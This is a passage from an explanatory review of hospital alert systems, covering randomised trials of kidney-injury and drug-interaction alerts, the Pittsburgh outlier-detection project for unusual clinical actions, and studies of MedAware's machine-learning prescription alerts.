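The simplest explanation is that the page did not change patients' care. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, patients in the alert group did not see more kidney specialists or have more creatinine tests, and they received just as many drugs that can damage the kidneys.

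A larger trial followed at six hospitals affiliated with Yale, four teaching and two non-teaching. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients to an alert in the health record or to usual care. This time clinicians responded a little, ordering more urine and creatinine tests and recording the diagnosis more often. But within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. The NHS's summary gives a relative risk of 1.02 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

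Both trials may slightly understate the effect of alerts. They randomised patients rather than doctors, so one doctor could have patients in both groups. If the alerts made doctors more watchful in general, patients without an alert would have benefited too, narrowing the difference between the groups.

### More deaths at two non-teaching hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals in the Yale trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without an alert, Physician's Weekly reports. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they led to seven extra deaths for every 100 patients.

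There are good reasons to doubt the 80% increase in deaths. It comes from a subgroup of two of the six hospitals, and when researchers divide a trial into several groups, one can easily look bad by chance. The increase is also implausibly large. Across the trial, the alerts led to a few more tests and better paperwork, and it is hard to see how those could cause so many more deaths. The alerts would have had to prompt a very dangerous treatment, and nobody has identified one.

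The result is not good evidence that the alerts kill patients, but it is a reason to run a trial at non-teaching hospitals and to count deaths when one of them switches such an alert on. The computer assigned patients at random within each hospital, so the difference can't be explained by non-teaching hospitals having sicker patients, and death is not an outcome that anyone could misclassify. An alert could plausibly do more damage where fewer kidney specialists are available to advise on how to respond to it.

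### Later trials, in which doctors did respond

The alerts in the first two trials may have failed because they didn't say what to do. The alerts in two later trials included advice.

Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse, including certain painkillers, blood-pressure drugs and stomach-acid drugs. The alert prompted clinicians to consider stopping these drugs. Clinicians stopped significantly more of them, but patients did better in only one subgroup, according to Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*. That subgroup result deserves the same suspicion as the one with the extra deaths.

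The other trial took place at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, China. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, sent a message to clinicians' mobile phones with the patient's creatinine result, a short list of standard measures and the number of the kidney service. To limit fatigue, the system sent at most three messages about any patient. Even this simple rule was less selective than intended. It fired for 4,536 patients, but only 2,208 of them turned out to meet the trial's criteria for kidney injury acquired in hospital. Among those 2,208, the messages changed care a great deal:

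| | Usual care | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within 2 days | 61.8% | 82.6% |
| Repeat creatinine test within 2 days | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| Urine test within 2 days | 13.0% | 36.2% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller within 7 days | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Dialysis in hospital | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| Death within 28 days | 34.0% | 35.6% |

The first four differences are far too large to be due to chance. The last two could easily be due to chance, and they go in the wrong direction. The main outcome, kidney function over the following week, was also about the same in both groups.

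This is the most informative of the four trials because doctors noticed the alerts and acted on them, yet patients were no better off. The result therefore can't be explained in the usual way, by doctors ignoring the alerts. The message listed the same general measures for every patient, and these may do little for most kidney injuries. The alerts may also have come too late, since creatinine rises only after the damage has begun. In either case, making the alert more accurate or harder to dismiss would not have helped.

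Earlier non-randomised studies, which are weaker evidence, had suggested that kidney alerts help patients. Li and colleagues count ten, seven of which reported better outcomes. Most of these probably compared one period or group of wards with another, so they are open to the same doubt as the fall in wound infections at LDS Hospital.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including all four of these trials. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Chen and colleagues conclude that the alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by as much as 10%. They rate the certainty of the mortality result as low, on a standard scale from very low to high.

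They also found that kidney injury got worse slightly less often with alerts, in 173 patients per 1,000 instead of 190. The benefit was larger when the alert came with advice on treatment. But randomised and non-randomised studies disagreed on this, and the randomised trials alone were not enough to confirm it. Dialysis was more common with alerts, at 68 patients per 1,000 instead of 59, and the randomised trials alone also showed this increase. It is unclear whether the increase was harmful, because some of these patients may have had dialysis they didn't need, while others may have got it in time because of the alert. The certainty of this evidence is very low.

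### Drug-interaction alerts and patients' health

Nearly every order entry system checks for drug interactions, and clinicians override most of the warnings. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that compared care with these alerts to similar care without them. Their search covered 1990 to the end of 2024 and found eight studies with 43,413 patients. Seven were randomised trials, five of which assigned whole groups, such as wards or practices, rather than individuals.

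Eight studies in 35 years is very little for software that hospitals use every day. Holbrook and colleagues call the shortage of good research surprising. Their combined results are:

| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Harmful interactions that the alerts targeted | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

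The alerts influenced prescribing, though the lower end of the interval is barely above an odds ratio of 1, which means no difference. But they did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. In one study, patients with alerts left hospital three hours earlier, a difference Holbrook and colleagues consider minor and possibly irrelevant.

The death rate was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, but these rates are based on very few deaths. There would have been roughly 30 with alerts and 15 without if the two groups were about equal in size and every study reported deaths. A handful of unrelated deaths in either group would change the ratio considerably, and the interval includes both a small reduction and a fourfold increase. These figures therefore don't show that interaction alerts cause deaths.

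Holbrook and colleagues found no significant improvement in outcomes that matter to patients, but this doesn't show that the alerts are useless. For harmful interactions, the data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds, which would be a major success, to a 34% increase, so the trials don't settle whether the alerts prevent them. For kidney alerts and death, the interval runs only from an 11% reduction to a 3% increase, so those trials come fairly close to showing that the alerts don't save many lives.

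The trials in the review also compared existing alerts with no alerts, and most of those alerts were probably as poorly targeted as the ones clinicians override elsewhere. A well-chosen set of interaction alerts might do better than the review's average, as the trial of high-risk warnings in nine intensive care units suggests, and a poorly chosen set might do worse.

A trial would have to be very large to settle the matter by counting deaths. Suppose that 0.07% of patients die without alerts and that alerts halve this rate, which is far more than anyone could reasonably expect. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 67,000 patients in each group, for a total three times that of all eight studies combined. Assigning whole wards instead of individual patients would require even more. Researchers would learn more from injuries that are more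 common and already recorded, such as a dangerously high potassium level after two drugs that both raise it, or a bleed in a patient on warfarin.

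## The Pittsburgh system that flags unusual care from past records

Every alert in those trials came from a written rule. Milos Hauskrecht, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, worked with physicians there on alerts that don't need such rules. According to the university's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, federal grants supported the project from 2007 to 2019. The project's hypothesis is that an action rarely taken for patients in a given condition is an error often enough to justify an alert.

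The group's method, which it calls conditional outlier detection, looks for care that is unusual for the patient's condition. An ordinary outlier detector would instead pick out patients with a rare disease or an odd mix of symptoms. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a heart-surgery patient who has been on the blood thinner heparin for six days. Her platelet count has dropped below 100 and is still falling, although she isn't bleeding. She may have heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a reaction to the drug that can cause fatal clots, and physicians would normally order an antibody test to confirm it. Most heart-surgery patients never need that test, but its absence is unusual for a patient with her symptoms.

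### From a daily snapshot to an alert score

The system takes a snapshot of each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day. It calculates 28 features for each laboratory test with numerical results, four for each drug and three for each procedure. In the heart-surgery data this came to 9,282 features per snapshot, covering 335 tests, 407 drugs and 36 kinds of procedure.

Hauskrecht and colleagues fitted a separate model for each test and drug. Most of the features have no bearing on whether a patient needs heparin, for example, and a model that used them all would pick up chance patterns. The program therefore sorts the features into groups, such as everything about platelets or everything about warfarin. It starts with the group that best predicts the order, then tries the others in turn, keeping each only if it improves the predictions, and stops after 15 groups.

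The models are support vector machines, which draw a boundary between snapshots that were followed by an order and those that were not. The program converts a patient's position relative to the boundary into a probability by checking how often past patients in a similar position received the order.

The system uses the anomaly score described earlier, Anom(*x*, *y*) = 1 − P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the patient's state and *y* is what staff did.

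Leaving out a drug or test also counts as an action. Staff have until the next morning to act, and by then the patient's state may have changed. The system therefore scores the same action against both snapshots and takes the smaller result:

alert score = min[Anom(*x*₁, *y*), Anom(*x*₂, *y*)],

where *x*₁ is the state on the first morning, *x*₂ is the state on the second, and *y* is the action in between.

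Suppose a patient took levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before her operation, and her hospital order runs out on Monday without a renewal. With invented probabilities, the calculation on Tuesday morning would be:

| Snapshot | Chance that a similar patient has no order | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | 4% | 0.96 |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | 10% | 0.90 |

The alert score is 0.90, so the alert fires if the threshold is 0.8. Suppose instead that staff left out a potassium supplement, and the patient's potassium was low on Monday but back to normal on Tuesday. The omission might score 0.95 against Monday's state and 0.20 against Tuesday's. The alert score would be 0.20, so no alert would fire for the problem that had already resolved.

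The second snapshot also delays the alert by up to a day. This matters little for a forgotten thyroid drug, but the alert would come too late to stop a single dangerous dose. The models take into account only whether a patient received a drug, not the dose. They would have treated the order for 38½ antibiotic tablets at UCSF the same as an order for one.

An omission may also look less unusual the longer it lasts. The time since the last order is one of the features, and in most past cases where a drug had been missing for a week, clinicians had probably stopped it on purpose. If so, an alert that staff miss on the first morning or two may not return.

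### What reviewers thought of 222 alerts

Hauskrecht and colleagues, who published their full account online in August 2012, ran their main test on the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients at a large teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. They fitted the models to patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to 1,608 patients from 2005 and 2006. They used the models to look for three kinds of problem: an omitted test, an omitted drug, and a drug that staff continued when they would usually have stopped it.

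The team built 1,149 models to predict staff's actions and dropped the 443 with a C-statistic below 0.68 because they predicted too poorly. The rest produced 4,870 candidate alerts, with no more than 20 from any one model. The team selected 222 of these, on 100 patients, for physicians to review. They favoured alerts with high scores. They also favoured patients with several alerts, so that a reviewer could judge several alerts from one chart.

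Fifteen physicians, working in groups of three, each reviewed 44 or 45 alerts and judged whether they were useful and whether they would act on them. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought so. By that standard, 121 of the 222 alerts (55%) were useful, and the reviewers would have acted on 114 (51%). The true alert rate rose from 25% for the weakest scores to 66% for the strongest.

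Laboratory alerts did better than drug alerts:

| Kind of alert | Useful, all scores | Useful, score of 0.8 or more | Useful, score below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test not ordered | 67 of 101 (66%) | 51 of 70 (73%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| Drug continued | 32 of 66 (48%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 22 of 47 (47%) |
| Drug not given | 22 of 55 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 of 45 (38%) |

This breakdown weakens the claim that a higher score means a better alert. Laboratory alerts made up 70 of the 99 strongest alerts but only 31 of the other 123, so part of the overall rise in usefulness comes from the larger share of laboratory alerts among the strongest. For the two kinds of drug alert combined, reviewers found 52% of the strongest alerts useful and 42% of the others. With only 29 drug alerts in the strongest group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

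The scores also separated useful alerts from useless ones only moderately well, with a C-statistic of 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The reviewers often disagreed about whether an alert was useful. Pairs within the same group gave the same answer for 59% to 80% of alerts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60. A different panel would probably have judged many individual alerts the opposite way.

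The group's first report on this study gave a steeper rise in the true alert rate, from 19% to 72%, although it had the same number of alerts and the same 121 useful ones. The figures probably differ because the team later changed how it converted the models' output into probabilities, as the first method can be inaccurate. The new scores ranked the alerts no better than the old ones, but some alerts evidently moved to a different score band. The same threshold, such as 0.8, can therefore select different alerts after such a change, and a hospital would have to choose its threshold again.

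### Two good alerts and two bad ones

Hauskrecht and colleagues describe four of the alerts in detail, and reviewers approved two of those. One of the two is the real case behind the thyroid example. A patient who took levothyroxine before surgery had an order for one week's supply but stayed in hospital longer than planned, and nobody renewed the order. A check on new orders would miss this because none was placed.

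In the other approved case, a patient in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, was taking furosemide, which lowers potassium. The patient's potassium was already low, and the system suggested a supplement. Experts could easily write a rule for this, much like the digitalis rule at LDS Hospital, but the system found the pattern without one.

Following either of the two alerts that reviewers rejected could have caused harm. One recommended heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient two days after heart surgery, when most patients would receive it. But this patient was going back to the operating room because of persistent bleeding, which heparin could have made worse. The bleeding appeared only in typed progress notes, which the system did not read.

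The other alert recommended stopping warfarin after a heart-valve replacement because a clotting test showed that the patient's blood was well thinned. The result would be high for most patients, but not for someone with a mechanical valve, who needs stronger protection against clots. The patient was also moving from heparin to warfarin, a normal sequence that the model did not account for.

Other false alerts occurred because the models treated each drug and test separately. The models could flag a drug as missing when the patient was taking a substitute, or a test as missing when staff had chosen a less common way of monitoring the same thing.

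### How unusual the weakest alerts were

The lowest alert score allowed into the study was 0.15. For an omission with that score, the model estimated that 85% of similar patients had gone without the same drug or test on at least one of the two mornings. Such an omission was common, but it qualified because it was among the most unusual examples for that drug or test, and the team wanted to cover many different drugs and tests.

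Reviewers still considered a quarter of the weakest alerts useful. Physicians reading a chart at leisure apparently approve a fair number of suggestions even when the care was common. The study did not include randomly chosen suggestions, which would have shown how often reviewers approve suggestions made without the model. Without that baseline, the 66% for the strongest alerts probably exaggerates how much the score contributes.

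Because the team favoured alerts with high scores, the overall figure of 55% does not apply to the 4,870 candidates as a whole. This matters less for the 66%, since a hospital could show only high-scoring alerts. But Hauskrecht and colleagues acknowledge that patients with several alerts tend to have longer and more complicated stays, so the results may not hold for simpler cases.

An earlier study shows how large such a correction can be. Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2007), in *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, used records of 2,287 patients with pneumonia to look for unusual decisions about whether to admit a patient or treat them at home. Three physicians reviewed 100 of the decisions, 21 of which the team had chosen because an early version of the detector flagged them. In this sample, half of the flagged decisions were questionable (the positive predictive value),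 and the method found 53% of all the questionable ones (the sensitivity). When the team corrected for the over-representation of questionable decisions in the sample, the positive predictive value fell to 32% and the sensitivity to 30%.

### Against the hospital's own rule

A direct comparison with a rule is more informative than a panel's approval. *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (Valko, Cooper and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for the heparin antibody test, because the hospital already had a rule to detect the reaction the test is used to diagnose. The data came from 3,949 heart-surgery patients, with a snapshot at each new platelet result. Physicians had ordered the test after 274 of the 34,589 snapshots. The team changed the data as if physicians had forgotten these orders, then counted how many of the omissions each method would catch.

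| | Hospital's rule | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed orders caught, out of 274 | 136 | 84 |
| False alerts | 1,752 | 453 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.2% | 15.6% |

The learned detector produced about a quarter as many false alerts but caught 52 fewer of the reversed orders. A hospital might reasonably prefer the rule for a potentially fatal condition. But the detector's threshold is adjustable, and Valko and colleagues report that it outperformed the rule on both sensitivity and specificity at other settings.

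The comparison favours the detector in one respect, because the team fitted it to physicians' orders and then treated those same orders as correct. If a physician wrongly omitted the test, a correct alert would count as false. The figures therefore measure how well each method reproduces physicians' decisions, which may differ from how well it finds patients with the reaction.

### Intensive care

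The group also tested its approach in intensive care, starting with a much simpler version. In *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach*, Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010) tried to predict which drugs patients would receive on their first day from five facts known at admission: diagnosis, age, sex, unit and a severity score. They built models for 152 drugs from 12,000 admissions, but only nine of the models were reliable enough to use.

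Six of the nine models produced a total of 53 alerts for 3,000 patients, about one for every 57 patients. The team estimated from physicians' answers that clinicians would follow at most 38% of the alerts, changing care for at most about one patient in 150.

Twenty-two of the 53 alerts concerned a missing painkiller, a combination of acetaminophen and oxycodone. The model's predictions for this drug had the weakest relationship with the physicians' opinions of whether the patient should receive it. The relationship was strongest for octreotide, which reduces certain hormones and can help control some internal bleeding, but only four alerts concerned that drug. Because the least useful model produced the most alerts, the system's low alert burden may not be much of an advantage.

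The full method needed more data. For an interim report, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues, in *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, used records from 24,658 intensive-care stays and more than 12,500 features. They also changed how they limited alerts. Instead of one threshold for everything, they set a separate alert rate for each action:

alert rate = α × usual rate of the action.

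The researchers set α to 0.05. If patients receive aspirin on 40% of days, for example, the system can raise an alert about missing aspirin on at most 0.05 × 40% = 2% of patient-days. For a drug that patients receive on 1% of days, the limit is 0.05%, or one alert per 2,000 patient-days. The formula prevents the model for a rare drug from producing too many alerts, and a hospital can adjust the total number of alerts by changing α.

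Sixteen physicians reviewed 400 alerts about missing drugs and tests. The true alert rate was 52% overall, 44% for drugs and 66% for laboratory tests. The team estimated that the system would raise between 0.55 and 0.95 alerts per patient per day. A 20-bed unit would therefore get 11 to 19 alerts a day, and roughly half would be false. Staff may find that tolerable alone, but they would receive these alerts on top of the existing ones.

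The group published its final intensive-care study in December 2016. It fitted models to 16,500 of the 24,658 cases, applied them to the other 8,158, and asked 18 clinicians to assess 240 alerts. The true alert rate ranged from 44% to 71%. It was 31% to 61% for drugs and 44% to 75% for laboratory tests. The results are close to those from heart surgery, which suggests that the method can work for more than one kind of patient. But the same group ran both studies in Pittsburgh.

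### How broad the coverage is

The main attraction of learned alerts is their breadth. At ten hours per rule, the figure for kidney-dosing alerts in long-term care, the 706 models that survived in the heart-surgery study would have taken about 7,000 hours to write by hand. But the number of models that survived varied greatly between studies:

| Study and type of model | Built | Good enough to use | Requirement |
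|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, first day: drugs | 152 | 9 (6%) | C-statistic of at least 0.80 and no sign of inaccurate probabilities |
| Heart surgery: missing drugs | 407 | 278 (68%) | C-statistic of at least 0.68 |
| Heart surgery: continued drugs | 407 | 231 (57%) | C-statistic of at least 0.68 |
| Heart surgery: missing tests | 335 | 197 (59%) | C-statistic of at least 0.68 |
| Intensive care, interim report: missing drugs | 1,075 | 156 (15%) | C-statistic of at least 0.75 and positive predictive value of at least 30% |
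| Intensive care, interim report: missing tests | 222 | 99 (45%) | C-statistic of at least 0.75 and positive predictive value of at least 30% |

The requirements explain much of the variation. Under the interim report's stricter standard, 85% of the drug models were too weak to use. The heart-surgery study also excluded any drug, test or procedure used in fewer than 20 patients. Because rare combinations have few cases, it is hard to fit models to them, just as it is hard for experts to write rules about them.

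A usable model may also miss a particular error. A model that predicts who receives digoxin, for example, might not detect a tenfold overdose. None of the review studies of drug and test alerts began with a list of known errors and counted how many the system caught, so the share of errors it covers is unknown. Leapfrog's test makes this kind of count for rules, and researchers could enter similar orders into a learned system.

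The method looks most promising for missing laboratory tests. Reviewers approved about two-thirds of these alerts in both heart surgery and intensive care. In the Leapfrog data, hospitals caught about a third of orders that required a follow-up test. The models can also detect when a treatment was never ordered, which Leapfrog's test doesn't cover.

The method also needs more expert work than its description suggests. Visweswaran and colleagues discarded an alert about missing oxycodone if the patient was already taking hydrocodone, a similar painkiller. Someone had to supply the knowledge that one drug can replace the other, because the computer did not learn it from the records. Researchers also had to choose the features, standardise drug names and recruit physicians to judge the results. This is still much less work than writing hundreds of rules, but a hospital would have to repeat some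 of it whenever it refitted the models.

Visweswaran and colleagues suggest that rules work best where the right care is well established, important and easy to write down, and that statistical models could cover patterns that are less settled or too complex to write as rules. The studies offer some support for this, but the less settled the right care is, the harder it is for reviewers to judge whether an alert was correct.

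### The comparison with override rates

Hauskrecht and colleagues compared their results with published override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety alerts. If every overridden alert was false, those systems had true alert rates of 4% to 51%, and the Pittsburgh system looks better. But the Pittsburgh rate is based on reviewers' opinions of charts rather than on what clinicians did during a shift, which is what override rates measure.

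The comparison with Pittsburgh depends on how true alerts are measured. At the hospital with the new commercial system, clinicians overrode nearly 96% of interaction alerts, which would imply a true alert rate of about 4%. But reviewers thought that clinicians had been wrong to override about 52 of every 100 alerts, so by the reviewers' standard at least 52% were true, close to the 55% in Pittsburgh. This removes the Pittsburgh system's apparent advantage, but it does not show that the systems are equally good, because the two panels judged different alerts by different criteria.

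The Pittsburgh reviewers were not treating the patients at the time. They said they would act on 51% of the heart-surgery alerts, but physicians on a busy ward might override most of the same alerts. Hauskrecht and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not measure fatigue or interruptions. It also could not show whether following the alerts would have helped patients, and the kidney-injury trials show that even a large change in care may not improve outcomes.

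### When unusual care is right and usual care is wrong

The 2007 pneumonia study describes how a model fitted to all patients may flag a treatment as an anomaly if it is routine for a small group but rare elsewhere. To make the comparison more relevant, the team tried comparing each patient with only the 40 most similar past patients. This helped a simple model considerably but did not help a more complex one, probably because 40 cases were too few to fit it well.

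Patients who resemble nobody in the records are even harder to assess. *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions* (Valko, Kveton and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that links each patient to similar ones and uses their treatment to estimate what she should receive. An isolated patient's nearest neighbours may be very different from her, but if they all had the opposite treatment, the method can wrongly flag hers as an error with high confidence.

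The remedy adds an artificial neutral point to the network and links every patient to it with the same small weight. This link has little effect on a patient with many close neighbours. For a patient with few close neighbours, it can outweigh the other links and pull the estimate towards "uncertain", so no alert fires. The correction should reduce false alerts about unusual patients, but it also gives those patients less protection.

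Unusual care can also be an improvement. *Outlier analysis for accelerating clinical discovery* traces several treatments, including aspirin to prevent clots, to clinical observations that differed from what physicians expected. A model fitted to older records would also classify the first physicians to follow a new guideline as unusual. An alert might then push them back towards the care that the guideline was meant to replace.

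The opposite problem is an error that has become normal. Suppose that 60% of patients in a certain state go without a test they need. Leaving it out then scores

1 − 0.60 = 0.40,

which is below any reasonable threshold. Ordering the test would score 0.60, so the correct action looks more unusual than the mistake. Refitting the model to newer records does not help if the habit continues, and it makes the problem worse if the habit spreads.

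Hauskrecht and colleagues conceded in 2007 that the method relies on the assumption that departures from local practice are worth an alert. Local practice is often a good guide because most care is competent, so a lapse such as the forgotten levothyroxine stands out. The assumption fails when a whole department makes the same mistake. A rule can catch that mistake because experts can base rules on evidence from outside the hospital.

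### Later work

The Pittsburgh project aimed to test its methods in real time as well as on stored records, and its last grant, from 2014 to 2019, was for real-time detection in intensive care. However, the University of Pittsburgh's list of the project's publications, which runs to 2019, includes no trial on a working ward. Several of the later papers used statistical detection to monitor the alert rules themselves. Hauskrecht worked with Adam Wright, who had found the broken amiodarone reminder in Boston, on methods for detecting sudden changes in how often rule-based alerts fire. This avoids much of the difficulty of deciding whether unusual care is wrong, because when a rule's alert count changes, an analyst can inspect the rule without interrupting anyone on the ward.

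Newer models could describe a patient's state in more detail. Researchers now train foundation models, which are large models that learn general patterns from very many records, on the sequence of events in patients' stays. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) cites work by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues that uses such models to measure how surprising clinical events are and to find the most informative ones. This is close to the Pittsburgh idea, and a model that follows the order of events might avoid mistakes such as the warfarin alert. But even if a model predicted usual care more accurately, it would still not flag errors that staff commonly make.

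A model can also learn from known errors instead of rare actions. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a system that combines rules with a model to check orders for anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clots. Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed every drug order and recorded why they intervened, and the model learned to predict which anticoagulant orders would need intervention. It can recognise a frequent error as long as pharmacists keep correcting it. Its coverage is narrower, because the model cannot learn about errors that pharmacists never notice, and most hospital decisions, including whether to order a laboratory test, do not go through a pharmacist.

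Outlier detection reached hospitals through MedAware, a commercial product. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes MedAware as using outlier detection to find possible medication errors.

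## MedAware: outlier alerts on prescriptions in live use

MedAware, a company in Ra'anana, Israel, sells software that detects outliers among prescriptions. Because hospitals use it during care, researchers have been able to record how physicians responded to its alerts, which was not possible in the Pittsburgh studies. A team in Boston has also measured how many of the software's alerts the hospitals' own rules would have raised.

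### Which prescriptions it flags, and when

The software uses a hospital's past records to build a model for each drug of which patients usually receive it and in what circumstances. It then flags prescriptions that fall far outside what is usual for the patient's condition, on the same principle as the Pittsburgh score. *Associations of physicians’ prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors* (Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues, 2020) lists four kinds of outlier: a drug that doesn't fit the patient, an unusual dose, a drug that conflicts with a laboratory result, and duplicate therapy.

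Rules are weakest on the first kind. Suppose a physician means to order metformin for a patient with diabetes and picks methotrexate from the list by mistake. To catch every slip like this with rules, experts would have to specify, for each drug, which patients have no reason to take it. A model of who normally takes methotrexate can flag the order even if nobody anticipated the mistake.

Unlike the Pittsburgh system, MedAware checks doses, so an order for 38½ antibiotic tablets should stand out. But its four kinds of alert all concern prescribed drugs, so none covers a forgotten drug or test. According to MedCity News, an alert can appear as the physician places the order, rather than after a daily snapshot. It can also appear later, if a change in the patient's vital signs or laboratory results makes a current drug riskier. This would cover the patient on digoxin whose potassium falls two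 days after the order.

Leviatan and colleagues applied the software to 1,652,896 orders at Sheba Medical Center, a 1,900-bed hospital near Tel Aviv, counting only problems that were detectable at the time of the order. It flagged 3,738 orders, or 0.23%. Conflicts with laboratory results made up 44.5% of the flags, unusual doses 34%, and drugs that didn't fit the patient 16.5%. Most flags fell in areas where American hospitals' rules did poorly on the Leapfrog test, which is a good sign for using the software alongside such rules.

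Some indirect evidence also suggests that the flags correspond to real mistakes. The software flagged 0.37% of physicians' first five orders for a given drug, but only 0.13% of their orders once they had ordered it more than 40 times.

According to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, a paper by researchers working on a similar tool, the report on MedAware's live use doesn't describe how the models learn, probably for commercial reasons.

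### A first review of outpatient records

Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, tested the software on five years of stored records from 747,985 outpatients who had visited practices affiliated with two academic medical centres in 2012 or 2013. The software raised 15,693 alerts, about one for every 48 patients.

The team checked 300 alerts against the patients' charts and judged about three-quarters of them valid. *Better medicine through machine learning* reports that 75% of the valid alerts were clinically useful. About 56% of the reviewed alerts were therefore both valid and clinically useful, which is close to the Pittsburgh heart-surgery result, though the match may be a coincidence.

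### Sixteen months on one ward

Gadi Segal, who headed an internal medicine ward at Sheba, led the first study of live use. Segal, Segev and colleagues added MedAware to the ward's existing rule-based system and followed every prescription for 16 months (*Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events*, 2019). *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions, a rate of 0.4%, or about four alerts a week for the whole ward. The Pittsburgh team's estimate for intensive care was far higher, but it covered missing drugs and tests.

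Sixty percent of the alerts came after staff had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed. The ward's staff judged 85% of the alerts valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to a change in later orders. (*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* counts 135 changed or stopped prescriptions, which would be 48% of 282, so the two sources probably differ in which alerts they include.) Even on a ward whose staff liked the system, physicians changed the order after only about half of the alerts they considered useful.

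The 43% is high for a drug alert, but there was no comparison group. A physician who saw a patient's kidney function worsen might have reduced the dose without an alert. This is especially likely for the 60% of alerts that followed a change in the patient's condition. The judges were also the system's users. According to BioSpace's *Sheba Medical Bolsters Patient Safety Practices With MedAware®'s Medication Safety Platform*, Segal said that Sheba had worked with the company to adjust the software to its patients and prescribing habits.

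### Fewer alerts and fewer corrections

Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, report that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than Sheba's older rule-based system and "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure appears to be a rate per alert, although the wording implies that physicians corrected far more prescriptions in total with MedAware.

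The likely source is a study of the older system that MedAware's *Alert Fatigue: Refining Accuracy to Reduce Burden* describes. At least one rule-based alert appeared on just over 37% of almost 400,000 prescriptions, and physicians accepted 5% of the alerts. Dividing 37% by MedAware's 0.4% gives 93, which is close to 100, and dividing 43% by 5% gives 8.6. The totals look quite different:

| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Older rules | MedAware |
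|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions with an alert | about 370 | about 4 |
| Share of alerts that physicians acted on | 5% | 43% |
| Alerts that physicians acted on | about 19 | about 2 |

By this rough count, physicians acted on about ten times as many alerts from the older rules. Many of those alerts may have been trivial, and accepting an alert does not always mean correcting an error. The comparison is also indirect, because the figures for the older rules come from 2013 data on 18 departments, reported in *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients* (Zenziper Straichman, Kurnik and colleagues, 2017). Still, a hospital that switched off its rules and relied on MedAware might lose many useful corrections as well as unhelpful alerts.

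On its page, the company says MedAware replaced an older drug-interaction database in the live study, but Segal and colleagues write that they used it on top of the existing system. If the older rules stayed on, physicians on the ward still saw all the old alerts and a few new ones. The study therefore supports adding MedAware to rules but can't show what would happen without them.

### How many alerts the rules would have missed

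Rozenblum, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues (2020) compared MedAware directly with rules in *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors*. They ran it on outpatient records from 2009 to 2013 at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital, which the hospitals' rules had already screened. MedAware produced 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing rules would not have raised.

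Reviewers examined a random sample of 300 alerts. The structured data in the record supported 92% of them, and 79.7% were clinically valid. The gap between the two figures is made up of alerts that were correct about the record but clinically unimportant.

A new alert is worth having only if it is valid, so the important number is how many alerts were both. It can't be read directly from the two percentages, but they set limits on it. Suppose that all 31.8 of every 100 alerts that duplicated a rule were valid. Then at least

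79.7 − 31.8 = 47.9

of every 100 alerts were both valid and new. If new and duplicate alerts were equally likely to be valid, the figure would be about 54. Either way, roughly half or more of MedAware's alerts pointed to a real problem that the rules had missed. This is the best evidence that learned alerts can complement rules.

This evidence covers only one set of rules, however. The Boston hospitals had dropped many unimportant interaction warnings, and their outpatient software included the amiodarone reminder that was failing for much of the same period. MedAware's alerts would probably duplicate existing ones more often at a hospital with a broader set of rules, and less often at one with few working checks beyond allergies.

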